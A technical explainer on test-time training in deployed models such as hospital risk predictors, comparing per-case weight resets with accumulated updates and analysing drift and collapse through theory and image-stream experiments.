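# Test-time training in deployed models: adapting to each case, resetting the weights, and drift when updates accumulate

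## How a model trains on the case in front of it

Test-time training updates a machine-learning model while it is in use, on the input that needs a prediction. Most models stop changing once their training ends. A hospital's risk predictor would normally apply the same weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training sets) to every patient. With test-time training, the software adjusts some of those weights to the new patient's data before computing the prediction. This adjustment needs no label, which here would be the patient's eventual outcome. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method for recognising objects in images, and other groups have since tried it on video, language and medical records.

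After making a prediction, the software can discard the adjusted weights and start from the original model for the next patient. Or it can keep them, so that the adjustments accumulate over thousands of patients.

### When a model moves to another hospital

*Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) examined how networks that warn of sepsis, a dangerous overreaction of the body to infection, perform on patients from hospitals other than those they were trained on. The study used 216,536 intensive-care stays from one Swiss and two American collections of records. Of 48 measurements that vary during a stay, such as respiratory rate and blood chloride, 18 to 29 differed significantly between any two collections on all four of mean, variance, minimum and maximum. A network trained on the Swiss records reached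 an AUC of 0.665 on patients from MIMIC-IV, one of the American collections, while a network of the same type trained on MIMIC-IV reached 0.750.

AUC, also written AUROC, is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random ranking scores 0.5. A loss of 0.085 is fairly large for a change of hospital. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) pooled 82 studies and found an average loss of 0.037, with about half of the studies losing more than 0.05. The AUC rose by more than 0.05 in roughly one study in twenty, so a new hospital can also have patients who are easier for the model to rank.

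The *source model* is the model as it stood when training ended, and a *distribution shift* is a difference between its training data and the data it meets in use. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a shift in the inputs, where the readings look different but the same readings still imply the same risk, from a shift in how common each outcome is. In a third and more difficult kind of shift, the same readings come to imply a different risk, perhaps because the new hospital treats infections earlier. A method that adapts to unlabelled readings can make use of a change in the readings, but it has very little to work with when only the risk they imply has changed.

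AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Halving every predicted risk leaves the AUC unchanged, but it could mislead a doctor, who might read "10%" for a patient whose true risk is 20%. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about one in five should have the event. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. In *Augmenting Mortality Prediction in Critically Ill Adults With Medication Data*, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) had the most stable ranking when it was applied to 4,878 patients from a separate period, with an AUC of 0.78, but its calibration was poor.

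A third quantity concerns the evidence behind a score. *Feature importance* rates how much each input variable affects the output. Lu and Nemati (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Training for Predicting Need for Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, compute it for measurement $j$ over $n$ patients as

$$I_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\partial \hat y^{(i)}}{\partial x_j^{(i)}}\cdot x_j^{(i)}\right|$$

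To calculate a measurement's importance, the slope of the output $\hat y$ with respect to the measurement is multiplied by the measurement's value for each patient, and the absolute values of these products are averaged across patients. If updates raise the importance of respiratory rate and lower that of blood urea, the model now relies on different evidence, though its AUC may not visibly change. High importance means only that the output is sensitive to the measurement. It does not prove that the measurement is a medically sound reason for the prediction.

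### The Y-shaped network

The network of Sun and colleagues is shaped like a Y. The stem is the *encoder*, a stack of layers that turns an input into internal features, and both branches use those features. The main branch produces the answer users want, such as the object in a picture or the risk of sepsis. The other branch solves a *self-supervised task*, one whose answers come from the input itself. In the original work, the program rotates an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the branch predicts the angle. The correct answer is always available because the program did the rotating.

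Other tasks can serve the same purpose. In *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues (2022) cut each image into small patches, hide 75% of them, and have the network fill in the missing pixels. A model can train on a patient record in much the same way, by hiding the oxygen saturation and a few laboratory values and predicting them from the rest.

Ordinary supervised training adjusts all weights to reduce one loss, a number that grows with the model's errors on labelled examples. Sun and colleagues add the loss of the self-supervised task. With $n$ training examples $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, they solve

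$$\min_{\theta_e,\theta_m,\theta_s}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[l_m(x_i,y_i;\theta_m,\theta_e)+l_s(x_i;\theta_s,\theta_e)\Big]$$

where $\theta_e$ stands for the encoder's weights, $\theta_m$ for the main branch, $\theta_s$ for the self-supervised branch, and $l_m$ and $l_s$ for the two losses. The result is the source model.

Then a new case $x$ arrives without a label. The main loss is now out of reach, because computing it takes $y$. The self-supervised loss needs only $x$, so the software reduces that one, and changes only the encoder:

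$$\theta_e^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta_e}\;l_s(x;\theta_s,\theta_e)$$

Sun and colleagues approximate the minimum by taking ten gradient steps, each of which changes every encoder weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The step size is 0.001, the same as at the end of training. Each step uses a batch of randomly cropped and flipped copies of the one image. The researchers also tried updating the self-supervised branch along with the encoder, which made a negligible difference.

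Finally the main branch, which has not changed at all, reads the features from the adapted encoder:

$$\hat y=f(x;\theta_e^{*},\theta_m)$$

The hope behind training on rotations to improve recognition of, say, a dog is that the shift has garbled the features for both branches, so that an encoder which again yields readable features for one branch does so for the other. A small step of size $\eta$ against the gradient of $l_s$ changes the main loss $l_m$ by roughly $-\eta\,\langle\nabla l_m,\nabla l_s\rangle$, so the main loss falls when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and rises when they conflict. The software cannot check which is happening, because $\nabla l_m$ depends on the missing label.

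The choice of task therefore matters. Sun and colleagues saw no gain on airplanes in one set of video frames, because most of those frames had black margins that revealed the rotation, and a plane in an empty sky often has no obvious right way up. Gandelsman and colleagues found that for some classes of objects, mostly photographed from above, training on rotations reduced accuracy while training on filling in patches still improved it. They also report that the method works poorly if the encoder was last trained on the main task alone. Test-time training then shifts the encoder back towards reconstruction, and the encoder loses features that the main branch depends on.

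### The line that separates the two versions

In pseudocode, with `E0` for the source model's encoder, `S` for the self-supervised branch and `M` for the main branch:

```
E = E0
for each new case x:
    E = E0              # standard version; delete this line for the online version
    repeat k times:
        E = E - step_size * gradient of l_s(x; S, E) with respect to E
    output M(E(x))
```

The marked line is a *per-instance reset*. It restores the source model's weights before every case, and Sun and colleagues call the result the standard version. Without that line, case number $t$ starts from the encoder that case $t-1$ left behind. They call this the online version, and *carry-over* is a plainer name for it. (The survey by Niu and colleagues uses "episodic" and "continual" for resetting and keeping.)

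When the model resets its weights after each case, a prediction depends only on the source model, the present case, and any randomness in the crops or masks. The order of patients doesn't matter, and a bad update affects only the case that caused it. Deleting the line of code that resets the weights makes updates carry over, so the thousandth patient's score depends on the previous 999 patients and their order. Reproducing that score later would require a saved copy of the weights from that moment.

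Sun and colleagues also changed `k`, from ten steps per image in the standard version to one in the online version, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of the reset. The per-image count is a little misleading, because a standard encoder is never more than ten steps away from the source model, while an online encoder has taken 10,000 steps by the end of a 10,000-image test set.

Sun and colleagues recommend the online version, which carries weight updates from one case to the next, when the cases come from the same shifted distribution or one that changes smoothly. Under those conditions, it was usually more accurate in their image tests than the version that resets. They were not worried about forgetting, since earlier cases already have their predictions and a case that came back would go through test-time training again. That reasoning is adequate for a stream of images under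 one kind of noise, but less reassuring for a hospital, where the second round would start from weights that have changed in the meantime. Gandelsman and colleagues reset the weights after every case, so they need not assume that successive inputs have anything in common.

### Entropy, pseudo-labels and retraining

Test-time training belongs to a wider family, *test-time adaptation*, which covers any method that adapts a model to unlabelled test data. Many members of the family have no self-supervised task. The best known is Tent, from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, which works by *entropy minimisation*. Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is over the possible classes $c$:

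$$H(\hat y)=-\sum_{c}\hat y_c\log\hat y_c$$

Tent adjusts a model's weights to lower the entropy of its predictions, which makes the model more confident. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. With two classes, a 70/30 prediction has an entropy of 0.61, a 90/10 prediction 0.33, and a fully certain one zero. Tent changes only the scale and shift settings of the network's normalisation layers, which make up under 1% of all weights. It works on batches of inputs, because on a single input the easiest way to lower entropy is to put all probability on the class that is already most likely. A similar method trains the model on a *pseudo-label*, which is the model's own prediction treated as the true label. Usually, the software uses a prediction this way only if the model is confident enough in it.

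Entropy minimization and pseudo-labeling both work on a finished model, whereas test-time training needs a second branch and joint training from the start. A hidden oxygen reading is a real measurement, so the target in test-time training is correct even when the model's prediction about the patient is wrong. The other two methods take their target from the prediction itself, so an update can reinforce a confident mistake. However, they train directly on the task of interest, while test-time training uses a proxy task. Wang and colleagues point out that too much progress on a proxy task can interfere with the main one.

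Tent also differs in its timing. By default, it computes the predictions for a batch before updating the scale and shift settings, so the update can only help the next batch. Resetting them after every batch would cancel the benefit, unless the software ran each batch again before the reset.

Ordinary retraining also differs from test-time training because it uses labels. Tranchellini and colleagues, for example, retrained and fine-tuned source models on between 5% and 100% of the labelled training data from the new site. Someone has to collect those patient stays and establish which patients had sepsis, and the result is still one fixed model for all patients. Test-time training updates the model on the current case before its outcome has occurred.

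### From resetting every time to never resetting

A reset policy can be any rule that determines the starting weights for the next case, not just the two extremes in the pseudocode. $W_0$ denotes the source weights, and $W_t$ denotes the weights after update $t$.

| Policy | Weights at the start of the next update |
|---|---|
| Reset after each case | $W_0$ |
| Reset at intervals | $W_0$ after every $T$ updates, otherwise $W_t$ |
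| Reset on an alarm | $W_0$ if a warning measure crosses its threshold, otherwise $W_t$ |
| Restore part of the weights | some weights from $W_0$, the rest from $W_t$ |
| Never reset | $W_t$ |

Researchers developed most of the intermediate policies for entropy minimisation and pseudo-labels, where the danger of keeping updates first appeared. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *collapse* for an adapted model becoming less accurate than the unadapted source model. A collapsed model often predicts only a few classes, whatever the input. The paper's simple remedy is to restore all adapted weights every 1,000 steps, which is every 64,000 images at 64 images per step.

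Resetting at a fixed interval ignores whether anything has gone wrong, so some methods reset in response to warning signs. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) track a moving average of the entropy and reset when it becomes very low, since a collapsed model gives nearly the same answer to every input with near-total confidence. In *RDumb++*, Mishra (2026) uses two drift scores as triggers, one based on entropy and the other on KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) measure how strongly the predictions in a batch concentrate on a few classes, and reset when this concentration exceeds its running average.

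Their reset is also partial. It starts at the output end of the network, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin, and reaches further back the more the concentration exceeds its average. Weights can also be restored at random. CoTTA, the method from *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022), returns a random portion of the weights to their source values at each step, 0.1% according to Press and colleagues. Over 1,000 steps, a given weight has about a 63% chance of being restored at least once. EATA restores nothing and instead adds a penalty that grows as the weights move away from their starting values. Tent in its online form and the online version of test-time training keep updating without resetting for as long as data arrive.

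Niu, Wu and colleagues object that restoring the weights after each sample or batch prevents the model from building on earlier ones, which is very wasteful when there are many. Lim and colleagues make the same complaint about full resets at intervals, and *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports sharp drops in accuracy right after them. If the American hospital's blood analyser reads slightly high on every sample, kept updates could gradually correct for that, whereas a per-instance reset forces the model to find the correction again for each patient, from that patient's data alone. But if forty patients in a row come from heart surgery, kept updates may shift the encoder towards them and make it less accurate for the forty-first, who has pneumonia. Both adjustments are stored in the same weights, with no labels to tell them apart, and a full reset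 removes them together.

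## Theory of how small updates add up

A single test-time update barely changes the weights. If a model keeps its updates, their long-term effect depends on whether thousands of these small changes cancel out, wander randomly, or accumulate in one direction. Theory only partly explains which will happen. Niu and colleagues conclude in their survey that test-time adaptation has no universal guarantee, since each known result holds for a particular loss, update rule and kind of data stream. The simplest case to analyze is a single update on a single input.

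### When one update helps

To a first approximation, an update helps when the gradients of the two losses broadly agree. Sun and colleagues turn this approximation into a guarantee. They assume that neither gradient is longer than $G$ and that the main loss is $\beta$-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance the weights move. Smoothness limits how far the approximation can be off:

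$$l_m(\theta-\eta\nabla l_s)\;\le\; l_m(\theta)-\eta\,\langle\nabla l_m,\nabla l_s\rangle+\tfrac12\beta\eta^2G^2$$

If the inner product exceeds some positive number $\epsilon$, then a step size of $\eta=\epsilon/(\beta G^2)$ lowers the main loss by more than $\epsilon^2/(2\beta G^2)$. The theorem is for convex (bowl-shaped) losses, though smoothness is enough for this argument. A hospital cannot use the theorem to choose a step size, because $\epsilon$ depends on the missing label.

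A toy model gives the condition a more concrete meaning. Take a linear encoder $A$, a main branch $v$ and a self-supervised branch $s$, each predicting one number with squared error. The inner product of the two gradients is then

$$(y-v^\top Ax)\,(y_s-s^\top Ax)\,(v^\top s)\,\lVert x\rVert^2$$

The update helps if both branches err in the same direction and weight the features similarly ($v^\top s>0$). It does harm if they weight the features similarly but one predicts too high and the other too low.

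Sun and colleagues also measured the inner product in their image network, on 75 test sets covering 15 kinds of corruption at five severities. Its correlation with the improvement in error was 0.93 for the standard version of the method and 0.89 for the online version. These correlations are strong, but each data point is an average over a whole test set, so they are much better evidence of which kinds of corruption the method handles well than of whether it helped on a particular image.

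The theorem also covers only the case that supplied the update. If a step on patient A carries over to patient B, its effect on B depends on the inner product $\langle\nabla l_m(x_B),\nabla l_s(x_A)\rangle$, which the theorem does not constrain.

This gap matters more after joint training. At convergence, the gradient of the summed loss with respect to the encoder is roughly zero, so the average main-task and self-supervised gradients roughly cancel. Unless both are zero, they point in opposite directions. On data that resemble the training set, many small updates accumulated without resets follow the average self-supervised gradient, which initially raises the average main loss. With a reset after each case, each case receives only its own update, and its two gradients can agree even where the averages conflict. To a first approximation, keeping updates can therefore help only if the distribution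 shift has changed those averages.

*CTA* (2025) treats conflicting gradients as a known problem of joint training and avoids it by training two separate models, one on labels and one on the self-supervised task. The self-supervised model then learns to match the features of the frozen supervised model. *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners* (2025) derives the best step size for a single update to a simplified one-layer transformer, and the resulting gain. The step size and the gain both depend on how far the pretrained weights are from those the new task requires.

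### What the information bounds cover

Lu and Nemati use information theory to ask which self-supervised tasks are suitable for predicting mechanical ventilation. Let $Y_m$ be the patient's outcome, $Y_s$ the answer to the self-supervised task, and $Z$ the encoder's features, all at test time. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$, in bits, and $H(A\mid B)$ is the uncertainty about $A$ that remains once $B$ is known.

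They assume a Markov chain $Y_s\to Z\to Y_m$, so that once the features are known, the self-supervised answer reveals nothing more about the outcome. This is a demanding assumption. If the task is to fill in a hidden oxygen reading, the features must already contain everything that the reading could reveal about the patient's risk. Their lemma is

$$I(Z;Y_m)\;\ge\;I(Y_s;Y_m)$$

The lemma follows in one line from the data processing inequality, because no step in such a chain can add information. The published proof also assumes that the features are at least as informative about the outcome as about the self-supervised answer. This assumption is unnecessary, and it is implausible for reconstruction, since a yes-or-no outcome carries at most one bit and a set of hidden measurements can carry many.

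The theorem built on the lemma bounds the error $p(e)$ from both sides, with $H_{\mathrm{err}}(p)$ denoting the entropy of a yes-or-no event of probability $p$:

$$H_{\mathrm{err}}^{-1}\big(H(Y_m\mid Y_s)\big)\;\le\;p(e)\;\le\;\tfrac12\,H(Y_m\mid Y_s)$$

The upper bound holds given the Markov chain, but the lower bound needs a further assumption. Fano's inequality gives a lower bound in terms of $H(Y_m\mid Z)$, and replacing $Z$ with $Y_s$ requires $H(Y_m\mid Z) = H(Y_m\mid Y_s)$, which Lu and Nemati assume as the "ideal" case.

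The assumed equality fails for rotation prediction. The program picks the angle at random, so the angle carries no information about the object. With two equally common classes, $H(Y_m\mid Y_s)$ is then one bit and both bounds equal 50%, which would mean that no network could do better than chance. But networks trained with rotation prediction recognise objects very well, so their features must carry far more information about the object than the angle does.

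The upper bound holds but is weak when the outcome is rare. At one of Lu and Nemati's test hospitals, 5.5% of stays led to ventilation, which corresponds to an entropy of 0.31 bits. If the self-supervised task gave no information about the outcome, the upper bound on the error would be 15%, while a model that always predicts "no ventilation" is wrong only 5.5% of the time. The bound falls below 5.5% only if the self-supervised answers remove almost two thirds of the uncertainty about the outcome.

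The definition of $p(e)$ is a bigger limitation when deciding whether to keep updates. It is the lowest error that *any* classifier could reach from the features, but test-time training leaves the classifier frozen. Reversing the sign of every feature would not change $p(e)$, but it would ruin the predictions of a classifier trained on the original signs. The bounds also apply to one set of features at one moment and do not describe how those features change over a sequence of updates. The bounds support choosing a self-supervised task that is informative about the outcome, which is how Lu and Nemati use them.

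### Why kept updates can change what a model relies on

During training, the labelled loss counteracts the self-supervised loss wherever the two disagree, but the labelled loss is absent when the model is in use. The simplest example of the consequence has two measurements. Its numbers are invented for illustration and do not model a real hospital.

Suppose each patient has a respiratory rate $x_1$ and a blood urea level $x_2$, both rescaled to mean zero. The encoder combines them into one feature, $z=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and a frozen classifier computes a risk score proportional to $z$. If the two measurements have the same distribution, the importance of each is proportional to the size of its weight. A frozen decoder $c=(0.6,\,0.8)$ reconstructs the measurements as $cz$.

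In training, the labelled loss favoured respiratory rate, while reconstruction favoured urea because its standard deviation in the training data was a third larger. Balancing the two gave $w=(0.8,\,0.6)$, so the source model relies more on respiratory rate. (A decoder fitted to that encoder and the training data would have the same direction as $c$ and a length of 1.04, rounded here to 1.) At the new hospital the two measurements are uncorrelated and both have variance 1.

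The self-supervised loss for one patient is $\tfrac12\lVert x-cz\rVert^2$. Because $c$ has length 1, one gradient step is

$$w\;\leftarrow\;w+\eta\,\big((c-w)\cdot x\big)\,x$$

Averaging over patients replaces the product of $x$ with itself by the identity matrix. Each step therefore closes a fraction $\eta$ of the expected gap between $w$ and $c$:

$$\mathbb E[w_t]=c+(1-\eta)^t\,(w_0-c)$$

With $\eta=0.05$ and one step per patient, the expected weights are:

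| Patients so far | Weight of respiratory rate | Weight of blood urea |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.790 | 0.610 |
| 10 | 0.720 | 0.680 |
| 14 | 0.698 | 0.702 |
| 50 | 0.615 | 0.785 |
| 100 | 0.601 | 0.799 |

After about 14 patients, blood urea has become the more important measurement, and after 100 the encoder's weights almost match the decoder's. No patient was unusual, and no prediction was used as a label. Each update improved the reconstruction, as designed.

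The change would be hard to see in the scores, because those of the source model and the fully shifted model have a correlation of 0.96. If the measurements are normally distributed, the two models order 91% of patient pairs the same way. The AUC could stay almost constant while the ranking of the measurements reverses. Whether the reversal is harmful depends on how the outcome relates to the two measurements at the new hospital, and the reconstruction loss contains no information about that.

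If the weights are reset after each patient, they are never more than $\eta kG$ from the source model, where $k$ is the number of steps per patient and $G$ is the maximum gradient length. With carry-over, the limit after $t$ patients is $\eta ktG$. For the settings Sun and colleagues used on 10,000 images, the limit is $0.01G$ with a reset and $10G$ without one. The weights reach these limits only if all steps point the same way. In the two-measurement example, resetting after each patient keeps the expected weights at (0.79, 0.61) when the model makes its prediction. Resetting after every ten patients would also prevent the reversal, but resetting after every 1,000 would be far too late, and the model would spend most of each cycle near $c$.

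Even when the weights are reset after each case, repeated steps on the same patient pull that patient's score towards the fully shifted model's. Each step multiplies the difference between the two scores by $1-\eta\lVert x\rVert^2$. For a typical patient in the example, $\lVert x\rVert^2=2$ and the factor is 0.9, so ten steps close 65% of the difference. Because the reset happens after the patient is scored, it protects only later patients. Limiting the effect on the current patient requires few steps or a small step size.

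The example assumes a mismatch between encoder and decoder. If $c=w$ at the start, the gradient would be zero for every patient and the updates would change nothing. Measurements are needed to determine how large the mismatch is in a real network and whether it persists in the same direction over thousands of patients.

### Random noise is a different process

Each patient's gradient is also partly random, so a long run of updates would move the weights somewhat even without a consistent direction. A constant pull of size $g$ moves the weights by $\eta gt$ after $t$ steps, whereas independent random steps of typical size $\eta\sigma$ move them by about $\eta\sigma\sqrt t$. If the pull is a tenth as large as the noise, its effect is too small to notice in the first few steps, matches the effect of the noise after 100, and is ten times larger after 10,000.

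Even square-root growth occurs only where nothing corrects the random displacements. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, studied networks that keep learning after they have reached their best performance. In directions where the loss rises, training tends to correct each random displacement, so the fluctuations stay bounded, with a variance proportional to the step size. In flat directions, where many settings of the weights do equally well, the weights diffuse without limit. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, had already found the same split, and also found that the internal representation of an input drifts more slowly if the input appears more often. If this held for models used in hospitals, their representations of patients with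 rare conditions would be the least stable, though that is a large extrapolation from a linear network.

One of Pashakhanloo's networks, a linear autoencoder, is close to test-time training on reconstruction. It compresses an input to a few features and rebuilds the input from them. Its features slowly rotate while the reconstruction stays equally good, and they rotate faster when the inputs vary more in directions that the learned features don't capture. In a hospital model, those might be measurements with little influence on the features. But Pashakhanloo's decoder keeps learning and rotates along with the encoder, whereas in test-time training the self-supervised branch usually stays frozen. A rotation of the encoder would then worsen the reconstruction, and later updates would tend to undo it. The frozen branch also causes the steady pull in the two-measurement example.

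*Context Collapse* (2026) analyses a loop without any anchor, in which a linear model repeatedly trains on data labelled by its previous version. The expected squared error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the typical error grows with the square root of that number, as distance does in a random walk. If each round's data are added to the earlier data instead of replacing them, the weights and the error stabilise.

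An experiment could separate pull from noise by adapting the model to the same patients in several random orders. Noise would move the weights to a different place each time, while a pull would move them to roughly the same place. Lu and Nemati suspect that "accumulated adaptation noise" shifted their model's focus away from the features it originally learned. If the focus shifted in the same way in every order, the cause would be a pull rather than noise.

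### Guarantees for a whole stream

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, extend the gradient condition from one update to a stream of batches. They require the average gradients to satisfy

$$\langle\nabla l_s,\nabla l_m\rangle\;\ge\;a\,\lVert\nabla l_m\rVert^2-b$$

at every point within some radius of the source weights. The number $a>0$ measures how well the self-supervised (or other label-free) loss aligns with the main loss, and $b\ge0$ allows for misalignment. They then ask how many batches a model needs after a shift before its excess error stays below a chosen level with high probability.

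If the misalignment is small enough, the recovery time is inversely proportional to $a^2$ and to the batch size, apart from a logarithmic factor. Halving the alignment $a$ therefore quadruples the recovery time. Recovery is also slower when similar cases arrive in succession, because they carry less new information. To account for this, Zhou and colleagues divide the batch size by $1+4\sqrt\varrho/(1-\sqrt\varrho)$, where $\varrho$ describes how slowly the dependence between batches fades. At $\varrho=0.25$ the divisor is 5, so 64 images are worth about 13 independent ones. A lower bound of the same order shows that no algorithm could do much better with the same kind of feedback.

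This describes the drawback of resetting in theoretical terms. If recovery takes 50 batches and the software restores the source weights after each one, the model never gets past the first fiftieth of the recovery. But keeping the updates does not solve the problem when shifts are frequent. The share of batches with too much error is guaranteed to be at most $\delta+(K+1)\tau/T$, where $K$ is the number of shifts, $T$ is the number of batches, $\tau$ is the recovery time in batches and $\delta$ is a small failure probability. With nine shifts in 1,000 batches and a recovery time of 50, this upper limit is $0.5+\delta$, or slightly more than half of the batches.

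The analysis is less reassuring about slow drift for two reasons. Zhou and colleagues assume that the weights stay near the source model, where alignment is plausible, so the theorem cannot show that they will stay there. They also measure excess error against the weights that minimise the label-free loss in that neighbourhood. In the two-measurement example those weights are $c$, so a model that had completely reversed its feature importance would count as fully recovered. When $b$ is too large, the guarantee no longer holds, and waiting longer does not restore it.

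Their measurements support the idea that alignment determines whether updates help or harm, at least for entropy minimisation. On three sets of corrupted images, the alignment was positive and Tent improved accuracy on all 15 corruptions in each set. When successive images were strongly correlated, the alignment turned negative and Tent collapsed.

### Errors that confirm themselves

Small errors can also build up through pseudo-labels. An update that reinforces one mistake makes similar mistakes more likely, and these mistaken labels become the targets for the next updates. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) analyses this loop in a model simple enough to solve.

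Under their definition, a model has collapsed if its probability of predicting some set of classes goes to zero even though those classes still occur. A sepsis model that has stopped predicting sepsis has collapsed, but one that is only less accurate than the source model has not.

Each case in the model is a single number $x$, drawn from a bell curve around $\mu_0$ for class 0 or around $\mu_1$ for class 1. The classifier stores an estimate of each curve and picks the class under which $x$ is more likely. When it labels a case as class 0, it moves its estimate of the class 0 mean a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the new data. This estimate starts out correct.

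Now let a share $\epsilon_t$ of the cases labelled 0 really belong to class 1. (Hoang and colleagues call this the false negative rate, a term that usually refers to the share of class 1 cases the model misses.) Errors go only in this direction, so every true member of class 0 gets the right label. If class 0 makes up a share $p_0$ of the cases, the classifier assigns label 0 to a share $p_0/(1-\epsilon_t)$. The cases with that label have a mean of $(1-\epsilon_t)\mu_0+\epsilon_t\mu_1$, which is slightly too close to class 1, and each update moves the estimate towards it. Writing $d_t$ for the distance from the expected class 0 estimate to $\mu_1$, Hoang and colleagues obtain their Theorem 1:

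$$d_t-d_{t-1}\;\le\;\alpha\,p_0\left(\lvert\mu_0-\mu_1\rvert-\frac{d_{t-1}}{1-\epsilon_t}\right)$$

If the classes are 2 apart and equally common, with $\alpha=0.05$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the first step gives $0.05\times0.5\times(2-2/0.9)\approx-0.0056$, so the estimate moves at least 0.0056 closer to the wrong class.

It is tempting to multiply this by the number of steps, but that would be wrong. As the distance shrinks, so does the movement, and with $\epsilon$ fixed at 0.1 the recursion settles at a distance of 1.8. The model ends up somewhat biased and still predicts both classes. In a collapsed model, the estimate for class 0 covers all the data and its mean lies halfway between the classes, at a distance of 1. To get there, the error share has to keep rising. Corollary 1 gives the condition for the distance to go on shrinking:

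$$p_1\;\ge\;\epsilon_t\;>\;1-\frac{d_{t-1}}{\lvert\mu_0-\mu_1\rvert}$$

where $p_1$ is the share of class 1. At a distance of 1.8, more than 10% of the cases labelled 0 must be wrong, and at 1.5, more than 25%. The model collapses exactly when the share approaches $p_1$, here 50%.

The loop itself accounts for part of that rise in errors. When the class 0 estimate moves from 0 to 0.2, the boundary between the classes moves from 1.0 to 1.1. With standard deviations of 1, the share of class 1 on the wrong side rises from 15.9% to 18.4%. But the derivation exaggerates the influence of these mislabelled cases, because it treats them as average members of class 1 when they lie close to the boundary. In the simulation by Hoang and colleagues, the classifier remained accurate without interference and collapsed when they flipped 10% of its correct class 1 labels at every step. The theorem therefore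 describes how a persistent source of errors can lead to collapse, but that source has to be something outside the loop, such as a severe shift or long runs of similar cases.

Hoang and colleagues also list the distance between the classes as a factor in collapse. Dividing the inequality by that distance removes it from the formula, so the distance can affect collapse only by changing the error share. Similar classes are easier to confuse, which is probably why they merge first.

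In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) attribute the initial errors to the shift itself. Before adaptation begins, the shift moves some features across the frozen classifier's boundary, and the model starts to overpredict certain classes. Entropy minimisation then pulls cases that the model classifies alike closer together, including the misclassified ones. The researchers trained a network on tissue images from one hospital and applied it to two others, where about half of the images showed tumours. At one, the source model called 62.8% of images normal, and adaptation corrected this to 52.4%. At the other, where the initial bias was more severe, adaptation raised the share from 85.0% to 100%, so the model collapsed and no longer detected any tumours.

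A proposition in *CAMA* (2026) covers the final stage, in which every case in a batch has the same top class. The average probability of that class is then at least $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the average entropy. This bound is about 90% at $L=0.1$ and approaches 100% as the entropy goes to zero. A gradient step taken directly on the model's class scores also widens the top class's lead, so the class stays on top. Because the proposition assumes that all cases already share a top class, it explains why a model keeps predicting one class, but not how it reached that state.

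Amar and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, distinguish *drift*, in which errors accumulate gradually, from *collapse*, in which they accumulate rapidly. Small biases can narrow the range of predicted classes even when all classes are about equally common in the stream. Amar and Lindenbaum propose the effective number of classes among recent pseudo-labels as a warning sign. A hospital could compute this number without knowing any outcomes, but it would be a crude signal with only two classes, and a real change in how common the disease is could also change it.

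Pseudo-labels do not always lead to this outcome. Niu and colleagues cite results in which self-training has bounded error when the data change in small, orderly steps. They also cite a two-class Gaussian model in which soft pseudo-labels derived from the training loss can approach the best predictor, while hard yes-or-no labels can fail.

Hoang and colleagues' theorem concerns pseudo-labels and does not apply to reconstruction losses, whose targets are real measurements. With these losses, the encoder still moves towards whatever reconstructs the measurements best, as in the two-measurement example, and the classifier may lose accuracy as a result. This movement does not depend on whether earlier predictions were correct, so a check for overconfident or one-sided predictions could easily miss it.

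## Image-stream experiments on keeping updates

Most measurements of how a model performs over thousands of kept updates come from experiments on images. Researchers can add noise, blur or artificial fog to labeled photographs to create a distribution shift of any strength and length. The model makes predictions and updates on these images without access to the labels. The researchers then use the labels to measure its accuracy and compare it with the accuracy of the unchanged source model on the same images.

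These experiments repeatedly use two collections of corrupted images. CIFAR-10-C has 10,000 small images in 10 classes, and ImageNet-C has 50,000 larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Both include each image with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severities. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10-C and 0.1% on ImageNet-C.

### One corruption at a time

In their 2020 experiments, Sun and colleagues ran each corruption as a separate stream, with the images in random order. At the highest severity of ImageNet-C, the source model classified an average of 14.4% of images correctly across the 15 corruptions. Test-time training with a reset after every image raised the average to 16.4%, and keeping the updates raised it to 33.7%. On CIFAR-10-C, the three averages were 66.7%, 69.0% and 79.6%. Glass blur on ImageNet-C was the one clear exception, with accuracy between 6.6% and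 6.8% for all three versions.

The version that kept its updates took one gradient step per image, while the version that reset its weights took ten. This difference probably doesn't explain the gap in performance, because the resetting version trained more on each image and, in preliminary runs, did almost as well with one step ten times as large. The version that kept its updates adjusted its weights far less for any single image and still did much better, so its advantage almost certainly came from training on earlier images.

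Its accuracy over time fits that explanation. On the corrupted ImageNet streams, accuracy had risen considerably after 10,000 images and was still rising at the end of the 50,000. On uncorrupted images, accuracy showed no visible trend, and the model that kept its updates averaged 68.8%, against 69.1% for the source model. Theory predicts that kept updates do some initial harm on data resembling the training set, but any such harm was very small at this step size.

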